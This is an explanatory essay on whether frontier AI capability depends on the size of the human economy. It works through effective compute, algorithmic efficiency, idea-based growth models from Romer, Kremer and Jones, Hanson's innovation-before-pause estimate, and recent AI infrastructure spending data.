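# Does Frontier AI Capability Depend on the Size of the Human Economy?

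## The question and the quantities it involves

A few companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, build the most capable AI systems. They train these systems in large data centers full of specialized chips, and they employ researchers to find better ways of using those chips. Customers and investors pay for this with income from the human economy. Would AI therefore be weaker in a world that was poorer or had fewer people, and would it stop improving if the economy stopped growing? The answers may change as AI systems take over more of the research that improves them.

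Frontier capability is what the best AI systems can do at a given time. It has no natural unit, so researchers build scales from test results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs and results of AI development, combines many benchmarks (standardized tests) into one number, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without that feature had gained about 6 points a year.

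### Compute and its three uses

Compute means the calculations that chips perform. Engineers count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic. Training compute builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers, often trillions of them, until its outputs improve. Experiment compute tests research ideas, mostly in trial runs that never lead to a product. Inference compute runs finished models for paying customers and the developer's own staff.

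Final training runs take up a small part of AI companies' research budgets. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put their share at about 10 percent for OpenAI in 2024, and at about 12 and 23 percent for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that the companies never released. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

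Training is a fixed cost. A developer can copy a trained model any number of times, but each use of a copy requires inference compute. Within limits, one kind of compute can replace the other, because a model that spends longer on a problem often solves it as well as a bigger model would. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation model of AI and the world economy, includes a tradeoff in which 10 to 100 times as much inference compute makes up for a training run one-tenth the size. This tradeoff holds over a few factors of ten at most. Beyond that range, a hard enough task requires a larger training run.

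### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Better software and methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which is how much AI performance a given amount of compute yields. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that advances in image recognition halved the compute needed for a fixed accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022. To measure a single improvement, researchers can train a model with it and then work out how much compute would give the same result without it. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, tested several improvements this way on a small language model. Three that work at any scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5.

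Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, using algorithms four times as efficient as those of a base year. The run then counts as 4 × 10^25 effective FLOP, because matching the model with the base year's algorithms would have taken that much physical compute.

The rate at which algorithmic efficiency improves is very uncertain. The studies that *GATE* draws on found that the compute needed for a fixed result halves every 9 to 16 months, a gain of 1.7 to 2.5 times a year. An essay on software progress in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. That guess includes post-training (the further training developers give a model after the initial run), which other estimates do not fully capture. The essay also attributes much of the gain to better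 training data, so the term "algorithmic" is slightly misleading.

Effective compute is worth tracking because performance has risen predictably with it. Researchers have fitted scaling laws, simple formulas that predict a model's error rate from the resources used to train it, and these have held up well as models have grown. They predict narrow measures of performance better than practical abilities. A model's error in guessing the next word falls smoothly as compute grows, but an ability such as writing working programs may appear abruptly. Effective compute remains the best single summary of what goes into a frontier system, although it leaves out some inputs, notably the supply of training data, and combines all software progress into one number.

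### The accounting identity

Four quantities multiply together to give the effective compute that the world buys in a year:

effective compute = size of the economy × share spent on AI compute × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

Price-performance is how much compute one dollar of hardware buys. *GATE* calculates it for Nvidia's H100, the leading training chip when the model came out. An H100 cost about $30,000 and could perform about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so one dollar bought roughly 10^18 FLOP a year.

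Suppose an economy produces $100 trillion a year and spends 0.1 percent of it, or $100 billion, on AI chips. If each dollar buys 10^18 FLOP a year, the chips provide 10^29 FLOP a year. Algorithmic efficiency is defined as 1 in this starting year, so effective compute is also 10^29. The table shows five ways to multiply effective compute by ten.

| Case | Economy ($ trillion a year) | Share on AI compute | FLOP a year per dollar | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective FLOP a year |
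|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.1% | 10^18 | 1 | 10^29 |
| Larger economy | 1,000 | 0.1% | 10^18 | 1 | 10^30 |
| Larger share | 100 | 1% | 10^18 | 1 | 10^30 |
| Cheaper compute | 100 | 0.1% | 10^19 | 1 | 10^30 |
| Better software | 100 | 0.1% | 10^18 | 10 | 10^30 |
| A bit of each | 200 | 0.2% | 2 × 10^18 | 1.25 | 10^30 |

A tenfold gain by any of these routes counts the same in the arithmetic, but the routes take very different amounts of time. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year needs 78 years to become ten times as large. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, and at that pace a tenfold gain takes just under six years. A tenfold gain from software takes about a year at the essay's best guess for the rate of progress, and a little over three years at the low end of its range. The share spent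 on AI compute can rise quickly, since it depends only on what companies and governments decide to buy, but it cannot exceed 100 percent.

The identity is true by definition, so it cannot show what causes what. The four factors also influence one another. Chip factories take time to build, so a sudden rise in spending pushes up the price of compute, and ten times the money buys less than ten times the chips. Software gains also depend on the amount of compute, because some methods work well only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a method might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4 in a run of 10^25. Josephson's review of past advances suggests that such methods account for nearly all of the cumulative gain. If so, a world with much less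 compute would also have worse algorithms.

The identity also gives a total for the whole world, but no single developer has all the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 10 and 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If half of that went to research and development, and a tenth of that half to final training runs, OpenAI's released models took less than 1 percent of the total. This is only a rough estimate, because the figures come from different years and the one-tenth share measures spending rather than compute. Still, it suggests that developers could put far more compute into a frontier model by using a larger share of the world's existing supply.

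### Three meanings of "depends"

People who argue about whether AI depends on the economy often have different claims in mind. One claim is about the level of capability at a given date. If the world had half its actual output, but the share spent on AI, the price of chips and the quality of software all followed the same path, it would have half the effective compute at every date. The compute behind frontier language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, so this smaller world would reach each size of training run about five months late. A world with a tenth of the output would be about 17 months late. These estimates are probably too low, since a smaller economy might also develop chips and software more slowly.

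Another claim concerns the speed of progress. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add if growth is measured in factors of ten. Training compute at the frontier has grown by 0.7 factors of ten a year, while economic growth of 3 percent a year is only about 0.013 on the same scale. If the size of the economy strongly affects the speed of AI progress, it must do so through the other three quantities, for instance because a bigger economy supports more research on chips and software.

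The last claim is that progress could not continue at all without a growing economy or population. Spending cannot outgrow output forever. Physics limits how cheap computation can become, so *GATE* caps both hardware and software efficiency. Well before such limits take effect, new ideas may become so hard to find that progress fades unless research effort keeps growing, as many economists assume in their growth models.

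Some of the three claims can be true while others are false. For example, if AI systems could do all the work of human researchers, progress might continue for a long time in an economy of constant size, but a larger economy would still have better AI at any given date.

### Output, people and borders

"The size of the economy" can mean total output, which matters for claims about spending, or population, which matters most for claims about the supply of new ideas. A billion people who each produce $100,000 a year have the same total output as ten billion who each produce $10,000, and they could spend the same amount on chips. But the larger population has ten times as many potential researchers, though a smaller share of them may get the education that research requires.

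AI may cause output and population to diverge further. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI systems that do research tasks on a fixed stock of chips. When these systems become more efficient, the same chips supply more research labor, even if the human population does not change. Tadepalli compares this effect to population growth among automated researchers.

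One also has to decide whose economy to count. About 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The American share is far larger than the country's share of world output, but the American economy does not support that compute alone, since OpenAI by itself has around a billion users across the world. The world economy is the better measure for judging how capable the best AI can be, while national economies matter more for which country builds it.

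### Why the question concerns the frontier

An ability that AI systems already have soon becomes cheap. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given score falls about 13-fold a year, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series answered 75 percent of the questions on a test of PhD-level science correctly, at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents a question.

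The price of a given ability falls 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. The decline slows as an ability ages, from about 75-fold a year at first to under 5-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates, made with other methods, that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Benchmark costs are also an imperfect guide to what businesses pay for useful work. But even the low estimates imply that prices fall very fast. At 13-fold a year, a buyer with a thirteenth of the budget waits only one year to afford the same work. The size of the economy therefore soon stops mattering much for abilities that already exist.

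The frontier is different, because everybody benefits from the same improvements. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, where more developers can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, where a given budget buys higher performance. Cheaper compute and better software produce both effects. Small developers catch up with last year's best systems while the largest spenders build better ones, so new abilities tend to appear first at the developers that spend the most. The exception is a task where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so more spending adds almost nothing.

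The human economy could affect frontier AI capability through money, chips and researchers. A larger economy can buy more compute with the same share of its output. A larger chip market can spread the cost of chip design and factories over more sales, which may make compute cheaper and speed up its improvement. A larger population has more people who could become researchers and find ways to improve chips and software.

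## Growth models in which ideas come from people

Economists studied the link between population and ideas long before modern AI, mostly to explain why incomes keep rising. Their models treat technology as a stock of ideas that researchers add to. Economists can use these models to work out how far a smaller world would lag behind a larger one, and what would happen to progress if the population shrank. The models apply to chips and software as well as crops and medicines, as long as people do the research.

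### Why a larger population has better technology

Most goods are rival. While one person uses a computer, for example, nobody else can use it. An idea is nonrival, because any number of people can use it at once. Romer built a theory of economic growth on this difference in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), and later received a Nobel Prize for the work.

Romer's example is a company that makes hard disk drives. Its engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a drive that holds 20 megabytes, and one factory with 100 workers makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the company needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can use the same design in both. If it also doubles the engineering time, the engineers might design a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories can make. The company would then have doubled all its inputs and tripled the storage it produces, which economists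 call increasing returns to scale.

The same reasoning applies to whole economies. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, contrasts computers with software. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use a spreadsheet program that was written once. Income therefore depends on the amount of capital per person, but on the total number of ideas. In a population ten times as large, with ten times as many researchers, everyone can use what all the researchers discover.

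A larger market also gives companies more reason to do research. A design costs the same however many units a company sells, and the company recovers that cost by charging more for each unit than the unit costs to make. More customers therefore make more designs worth paying for. But in Romer's 1990 model, growth depends on human capital, the skills that people gain through education and training, and even an economy with many people may not grow at all if it has too little human capital.

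### Population and technology over the very long run

If more people find more ideas, technology should have advanced faster as the world's population grew. Kremer (1993) tested this in *Population Growth and Technological Change* against population estimates that go back a million years. In Kremer's model, each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. Technology also limits how many people the land can feed. When a better tool or crop raises income, the population grows until income falls back to its earlier level.

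These two assumptions create a feedback loop, in which more people find more ideas and better technology supports more people. Each time the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too. That is much faster than exponential growth, where the rate stays the same.

The population estimates fit this pattern until recently. World population grew by less than 0.00073 percent a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, by 0.037 percent a year from then until the year 1, by 0.073 percent a year from then until 1600, and by about 2 percent a year in the 1960s. The ancient figures are rough, but growth was certainly very slow then. Kremer found a strong relationship between population size and growth rate across 37 periods, and three other sets of population estimates gave similar results. The pattern broke down after the 1960s, when rising incomes led people to have fewer children.

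Inventions may also have made room for more people. Kremer's model includes that effect, but we cannot tell from the population figures alone whether people also caused the inventions. Better evidence comes from regions that lost contact with one another. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If population drives technology, the larger regions should have advanced further by about 1500, when European voyages began to reconnect them.

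| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by size. The Old World was ahead of the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. The people of mainland Australia were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, far smaller than Tasmania, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If size made no difference, there would be a 1 in 24 chance of the four inhabited regions falling into this order.

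The sample is small, and the regions also differed in climate, native crops and animals. Still, inventions cannot have caused a region's land area, so reverse causation does not explain the ranking. The idea that technology speeds up by itself as it advances does not explain it either, because an isolated island would then have kept pace with a continent.

### Why more researchers have not brought faster growth

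The models of Romer and Kremer share a prediction that fails for modern economies. If the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers, then growth should have sped up enormously during the twentieth century, as rich countries employed many more of them. In fact, income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, pointed out this conflict and changed Romer's model to remove it. The new equation for ideas is

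dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and L is research effort, the total input to research. The constant δ (delta) stands for how productive researchers are in general. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.75, they make only 1.68 times as much. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

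growth rate of A = δ L^λ / A^β

If β is zero, the growth rate depends only on research effort, as in the older models. If β is above zero, each advance makes the next one harder, and a constant number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Growth can stay steady only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β. The growth rate of L^λ is λ times that of research effort, and the growth rate of A^β is β times that of technology. Setting the two equal gives

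growth of technology = (λ/β) × growth of research effort

The central result of semi-endogenous growth theory is that growth comes from research inside the economy but lasts only if research effort keeps growing. The share of people who do research cannot exceed 100 percent, so in the very long run research effort cannot grow faster than the population, unless something other than people can do research.

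The returns to research, λ/β, are the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that λ is 0.75 and uses round growth rates for the whole economy, 4 percent a year for research effort and 1.25 percent for productivity. The formula then gives a β of 0.75 × 4 / 1.25, or 2.4, so the returns to research are about 0.31. At that value, doubling cumulative research effort improves technology by only 24 percent.

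### How quickly ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tests whether β is above zero by comparing research effort with the progress it produced, both in the whole American economy and in particular cases, including computer chips, several crops, and treatments for cancer and heart disease. If ideas were not getting harder to find, more research effort would have brought faster growth. In almost every case, growth was steady or slowing while research effort rose.

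Computer chips are the best-known case. Between 1971 and 2010, the number of transistors that fit on a chip doubled about every two years (Moore's law), or grew about 35 percent a year. Keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If β had been zero, the growth rate would have risen by the same factor.

An 18-fold rise over about four decades is roughly 7 percent a year. If λ is 1, then β for chips is 7 divided by 35, or 0.2. The same method gives a β of about 3 for the American economy as a whole and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. Chips have the lowest β, even though they needed so many more researchers, because they improved so much. Each doubling of density raised the effort needed for the next by only about 15 percent, but there were about 20 doublings. In the economy as a whole, each doubling of productivity makes further progress eight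 times as hard.

The table works out what these values imply when λ is 1 and technology grows at its steady rate.

| Technology | β | Returns to research (λ/β) | With twice the research effort | With a tenth of the research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 5 | 32 times the level | 1/100,000 of the level |
| American economy | 3 | 0.33 | 1.26 times the level | 46% of the level |
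| Corn and soybeans | 6 to 7 | 0.14 to 0.17 | 1.10 to 1.12 times the level | 68 to 72% of the level |

Part of the gap in β between chips and the economy comes from measuring progress in different units. Transistor density can rise a millionfold without making computers a million times as useful, and a measure that rises faster yields a lower β. The chip figures are therefore a better guide to the supply of compute than to its usefulness.

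The estimate for the whole economy is weaker than it looks because it comes from two trends, rising research effort and steady or falling productivity growth. A β of 3 would produce this pattern if researchers drive progress, but the pattern would look much the same if the extra researchers had added almost nothing. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) concludes that the usual figure for returns to research, about 0.32, is reliable only if one already accepts the model's assumption about how research effort matters. The raw American data give no particular support to that assumption.

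The ancient record also fits poorly with a β as high as 3. When Kremer put Jones's equation into the population model, the growth rate of population became proportional to population raised to a power that depends on β and on land's share of income. If β is 3, λ is 1 and land earns a third of income, the power is zero, and population growth would never have accelerated. With a land share of a tenth, which Kremer uses when the model includes capital, the power is 0.7. Kremer's rough estimates of this power from the data range from 0.9 to 1.4. Ideas may have become harder to find only in recent centuries, or other changes may have offset the difficulty. Either possibility is a reason not to treat β as a constant.

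### How far behind a smaller world would be

Population size matters in all these models. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, explains that it affects either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income. In Romer's model, a world with more researchers keeps pulling further ahead. In Jones's own model, two worlds whose research effort grows at the same rate make technological progress at the same rate, but the smaller one always has a lower level of technology.

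How many years behind would it be? Suppose that one world always has a tenth of the other's research effort, and that effort in both grows at a yearly rate g. The smaller world matches the larger one's present technology once its own effort has grown tenfold. That takes

years of delay = ln 10 / ln(1 + g)

If research effort grows by 1 percent a year, the delay is about 231 years. At 7 percent, roughly the rate for chip research, it is 34 years. If inputs quadruple every year, it is 1.7 years. The delay doesn't depend on λ or β, which determine only how much worse the smaller world's technology is at a given moment. For chips, the smaller world would have a hundred-thousandth of the larger world's transistor density, a gap of almost 17 doublings, which take about 33 years under Moore's law.

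These figures are calculated from the model and assume that λ, β and δ are the same in both worlds, that research effort has grown at the same constant rate for a long time, and that the smaller world learns nothing from the larger one. Because of the last assumption, the formula can't be applied to individual countries. As Jones notes in the 2021 paper, Luxembourg and Singapore do not rely only on ideas from their own researchers. For most purposes, the relevant population is the combined population of all countries that share ideas. Constant growth is also a strong assumption when inputs quadruple every year, because ten years at that rate would multiply them by about a million.

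The earlier estimate of a delay of about 17 months for a world with a tenth of the output assumed that both worlds had equally good chips. If the smaller world had also had a tenth of the chip researchers since the 1970s or earlier, its chips could be decades behind. A world that shrank only recently would still have most of the benefit of past research.

Technology growth can take a long time to reach its long-run rate after a change. Jones considers an economy in which technology grows by 2 percent a year, although its long-run rate is 1 percent. Growth falls halfway to the long-run rate in 14 years if β is 3, but takes about 200 years if β is 0.2, the value found for chips. Slower population growth might therefore have little effect on chips for a long time, provided the world kept moving more people into chip research.

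Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only about 0.3 percentage points of the 2 percent yearly growth in American income per person since the 1950s. The growing share of people who do research adds about 0.7 points, and rising education adds 0.5. Better use of people's talents, as barriers against women and Black Americans fell, adds perhaps 0.3, and a higher employment rate adds 0.2.

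All of these except population growth have a ceiling. Once the others reach theirs, Jones's model implies that growth in income per person will fall to about 0.3 percent a year if the labor force grows by 1 percent a year. Growth in research employment has already slowed in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 4.1 percent a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.8 percent between 2003 and 2018. With China and Russia included, it slowed much less, from 3.2 percent a year between 1991 and 2003 to 3.0 percent between 2003 and 2018.

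But the number of researchers is still far below its limit. Jones estimates that there are fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, out of more than 7 billion people, and suggests that the number could rise by a factor of 3 to 7 as China, India and other countries develop. A sevenfold rise would allow research effort to grow by 4 percent a year for 50 years without population growth. The long-run dependence on population is therefore a poor guide to the next few decades.

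### What happens if the population shrinks

A constant population would keep finding ideas, and technology would improve without limit but more and more slowly. How much this slowdown matters depends on β. With a β of 0.2, the model implies that if the number of chip researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, transistor density would have risen about 700-fold by 2010, instead of the actual 740,000-fold or so. The first 700-fold increase actually took 19 years, so the world in 2010 would have had the chips of about 1990.

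A shrinking population is worse. Jones, in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), notes that women in high-income countries have about 1.7 children on average, fewer than the two or slightly more that keep a population constant. If this continues and spreads, the world's population will fall. Suppose that it falls at a yearly rate η (eta), and that the number of researchers falls with it. Each generation then adds fewer ideas than the one before, and the total approaches a limit:

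final technology / present technology = (1 + βg / λη)^(1/β)

Here g is the current growth rate of technology, and Jones sets both g and η at 1 percent a year. With λ at 1 and β at 3, the expression is the cube root of 4, so income per person levels off about 60 percent above today's level. With λ at 0.75 and β at 2, it levels off about 90 percent above today's level. Even if ideas do not get harder to find, income rises by only 170 percent before it levels off. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result, because living standards stagnate while the population slowly vanishes.

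The limit is much higher for a technology in which ideas get harder to find only slowly. For chips, with a β of 0.2 and growth of 35 percent a year, the same formula gives a maximum further improvement of about 33,000-fold, even if the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year. Physical limits might well stop transistors from shrinking before then. A falling population could therefore stop growth in living standards long before it stopped progress in a young technology.

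In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, the economist Robin Hanson estimates how much innovation would take place in total if the world economy grew for about 30 years, until the population peaked, and then shrank forever. He assumes that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the economy, and measures the total in years of innovation at the old rate of growth.

Call the economy's doubling time before the peak D and its halving time afterwards H. If output at the peak is 1, a forever-shrinking economy produces a finite total of H / ln 2. An economy that kept growing would produce (D / ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1) in its next T years. Setting these equal and solving for T gives

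T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

The world economy has doubled about every 23.9 years since 1980. If women average 1.48 children, the population halves every 60 years, and T is about 43 years. Adding the 30 years before the peak gives a total of 73 years' worth of innovation. At 1.05 children, the halving time is 30 years and the total is 58. At 1.68 children, the halving time is 120 years and the total is 92. Hanson therefore expects roughly 60 to 90 years' worth of innovation before a pause that could last for centuries.

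Hanson's estimate does not depend on how quickly ideas get harder to find. In Jones's equation with λ at 1, technology depends only on the total amount of research people have done, so a given amount yields the same technology whether it takes 40 years or 400. Hanson's estimate also agrees well with Jones's. If population falls by 1 percent a year, Hanson's formula gives 47 years' worth of innovation after the peak. At 1 percent growth a year, that is a gain of 60 percent, the same as the lower of Jones's two figures. If λ is below 1, the pause comes later, because researchers spread over a longer period duplicate less of one another's work.

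Hanson sees a way out if cheap AI with human-level abilities arrives before the economy has shrunk too far, since machines could then replace the missing people, but thinks that reaching this level in time will be quite a challenge. The essay's dates imply that Hanson's estimates run from about 2024, and AI progress since then makes this doubt hard to defend. By late 2026, the best AI systems often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They are not yet reliable enough to take over most jobs completely, which Hanson's way out requires them to do cheaply across the economy. Still, even the shortest of Hanson's estimates leaves more than half a century for the remaining progress, and the population has not yet begun to fall.

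### Whether institutions matter more than numbers

A commenter on Hanson's essay argued that innovators with much better institutional support could produce more than they do today, even if the world had a tenth of its present population. In Jones's equation, better institutions would raise δ. If λ is 1, making each researcher ten times as productive makes up for having a tenth as many. If λ is 0.75, researchers need to be only 5.6 times as productive, because a smaller group duplicates less work.

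Institutions make a large difference between countries, and Kremer accepts that they may explain most of the variation in research output from place to place and over short periods. Belgium is richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), despite having fewer people, because its skills and institutions allow it to use inventions from the whole world. Kremer also considers whether crowding makes people poorer and therefore less inventive. For this to make a larger population do less research in total, each person's chance of inventing something would have to rise faster than the cube of income, which seems a very strong effect.

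Better institutions, like more education, can raise research output but cannot keep raising it forever, while ideas keep getting harder to find. It is also unclear how to get such large gains. Hanson notes that companies and governments have long tried to promote innovation locally, without much success.

A related objection concerns the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, reviewed the debate for the OECD and found considerable agreement about the data, but the causes are less clear. *Something is getting harder to find but it's not ideas* points out that research inputs may have grown faster than results for reasons unrelated to a shortage of good ideas. The technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison has suggested that red tape and changes in culture made researchers less productive. If so, β is lower than the estimates imply, and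 reform could restore much of the lost progress without adding researchers.

Red tape probably explains some of the decline in fields such as medicine, where new treatments need official approval. It is less convincing as a general explanation because Bloom and colleagues found the same decline in chips, crops and company data. A common cause, such as worse management of research everywhere, might explain these declines, but it would have to account for an 18-fold fall in research productivity in chip making, where companies had strong commercial reasons to cut waste.

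### Growth that depends on research per product

Some economists accept that research drives growth but deny that growth requires a growing population. The economist Philip Trammell explains their models in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*. In these models, a company can earn back the cost of developing a product only if others cannot copy it. When the population grows, companies therefore create more kinds of products, and the number of researchers per product stays the same.

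Suppose a million researchers work on 10,000 products, 100 on each. If the population doubles, two million researchers work on 20,000 products, still 100 on each. These models assume that a research team of constant size can keep improving a product at a constant percentage rate, so doubling the population gives people more products to choose from, but each product improves no faster than before. This explains why growth has stayed steady while the number of researchers has risen. It also means that progress could continue indefinitely with a constant population.

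Bloom and colleagues appear to contradict this, because they found that research on individual products such as chips had to grow to keep progress steady. Trammell does not think their results settle the matter, and cites a reply by Aghion and other economists. When one product becomes too hard to improve, companies may replace it with a new one that has more room for improvement. Research on each old product then becomes less productive, but the economy as a whole does not slow down.

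Trammell found a different problem with these models. If 100 researchers can keep a product improving at a constant rate, moving everyone onto a few products should make those products improve much faster. Most of the models also assume that enough of the old products can make up for a lack of new ones. Together, these assumptions imply that an economy could reach unlimited output in almost no time by rapidly cutting the number of products. That is hard to believe, especially since any country or large company could have tried it.

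Only the earliest of these models, which the economist Alwyn Young published in 1998, avoids this result. In Young's model, adding researchers to a single product soon stops helping. Trammell's best guess is that research productivity fell mostly because ideas got harder to find, but he thinks the other models deserve some weight because many growth economists accept them.

For frontier AI, the choice between these theories matters less than it does for the whole economy. AI depends on a small group of technologies, mainly chips and software. A smaller world could give up work on other products and still assign as many researchers to these technologies as the present world does. If Young is right, it might not need that many. The evidence from individual products also applies directly to AI. Chips improved steadily only because research on them grew by about 7 percent a year, whatever happened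 to the number of products elsewhere in the economy.

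## How spending on compute depends on the size of the economy

Like the disk drive design in Romer's example, an AI model costs the same to develop however many customers use it. Epoch AI points out that developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, while a running copy needs only a few dozen. Nobody would spend as much on educating one person as on training a model, because one person can do only one person's work. Developers can recover the cost of a training run from millions of customers, so the amount worth spending depends on how many customers there are.

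### Why a larger market pays for larger training runs

Consider a developer deciding how much training compute, C, to buy at a price of p per unit. The size of its market is M. Each unit of the market brings in a·C^ε after the cost of running the model. Here a is a constant, and ε (epsilon) measures how quickly a model becomes more valuable as its training compute grows. The developer's profit is

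profit = M·a·C^ε − p·C

More compute is worth buying until the last unit adds only as much income as it costs. At that point ε·M·a·C^(ε−1) equals p, and solving for C gives

C = (ε·a·M / p)^(1/(1−ε))

If ε is 0.3, the exponent is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. In a market ten times as large, the most profitable amount of training compute is therefore about 27 times as large (10^1.43). The developer has ten times as many customers, and the larger training run makes the model 2.7 times as valuable to each of them. The developer's income also rises 27-fold, so spending on training stays at 30 percent of income. If the developer's most profitable choice in the original market was to spend $10 billion on training and earn $33 billion, it would spend $268 billion and earn $894 billion in the larger one.

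The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it.

| ε | Value per customer with ten times the training compute | Best training compute in a tenfold market | Best training compute in half the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 times | 13 times | 46% |
| 0.3 | 2 times | 27 times | 37% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 100 times | 25% |

Epoch AI's work on the tradeoff between training and inference suggests that ε could be quite high. In its formula, an AI system's output is proportional to I × T^c, where I is inference compute, T is training compute and c is around 1, so doubling both kinds of compute roughly quadruples output. If customers paid a fixed price per unit of output, ε would equal c, and at a value of 1 or more there would be no limit to how much training was worth buying. In practice, the price falls as AI does more of a given kind of work, and more training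 eventually stops helping with a task. Both effects keep ε below 1, but 0.3 is not a measured value.

The calculation also assumes the price of compute stays the same, although a sudden jump in demand would raise it. If the price tripled, the tenfold market would justify only 5.6 times as much training compute. The effect of market size also depends on competition. If a tenfold market attracted ten times as many equally successful developers, each would have the same number of customers as before and would train a model of the same size. Total spending would rise without advancing the frontier. A few companies currently dominate the market, so most of the effect of market size probably remains.

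The first section's estimate was based on a world with a tenth of the output that spends the same share of it on AI, and so has a tenth of the compute. If training budgets follow the formula instead, that world would also spend a smaller share on training. With ε at 0.3, it would have 1/27 of the training compute and be about 25 months behind rather than 17.

### Where the recent growth in spending came from

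Five American companies do most of the spending on AI infrastructure: Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent company, Alphabet. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up these companies' capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, data centers and power supply. It compares the total with US gross domestic product (GDP) and with private fixed investment, which is what businesses and households spend on buildings, equipment and similar assets.

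| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of the five companies ($ billion) | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Relative to US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Relative to US private fixed investment | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% | 19.2% |

On these figures, capex grows 4.9-fold between 2022 and 2026, while US GDP grows only 1.24-fold, and part of that is inflation. If the companies had kept spending 0.6 percent of GDP, their capex in 2026 would be about $190 billion. Almost all of the increase therefore comes from a rise in capex as a share of GDP. For comparison, investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the late 1990s.

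The ratios are approximate. They compare the companies' worldwide spending with the GDP of the United States alone. The companies also define capex differently from one another, and Wachter and Wachter did not adjust for inflation. The totals include Amazon's warehouses and other assets that have little to do with AI, but leave out xAI and several smaller data center owners, which spent about $38 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter estimated the 2027 figure from contracts and company statements because no company had published a forecast for that year.

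A measure that covers only spending inside the United States shows a smaller rise. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) puts business spending on computers, telecommunications equipment and data center construction at 2.5 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 1.3 percent between 2009 and 2024. That is an increase of 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points on Wachter and Wachter's measure. On either measure, spending has grown far faster than the economy.

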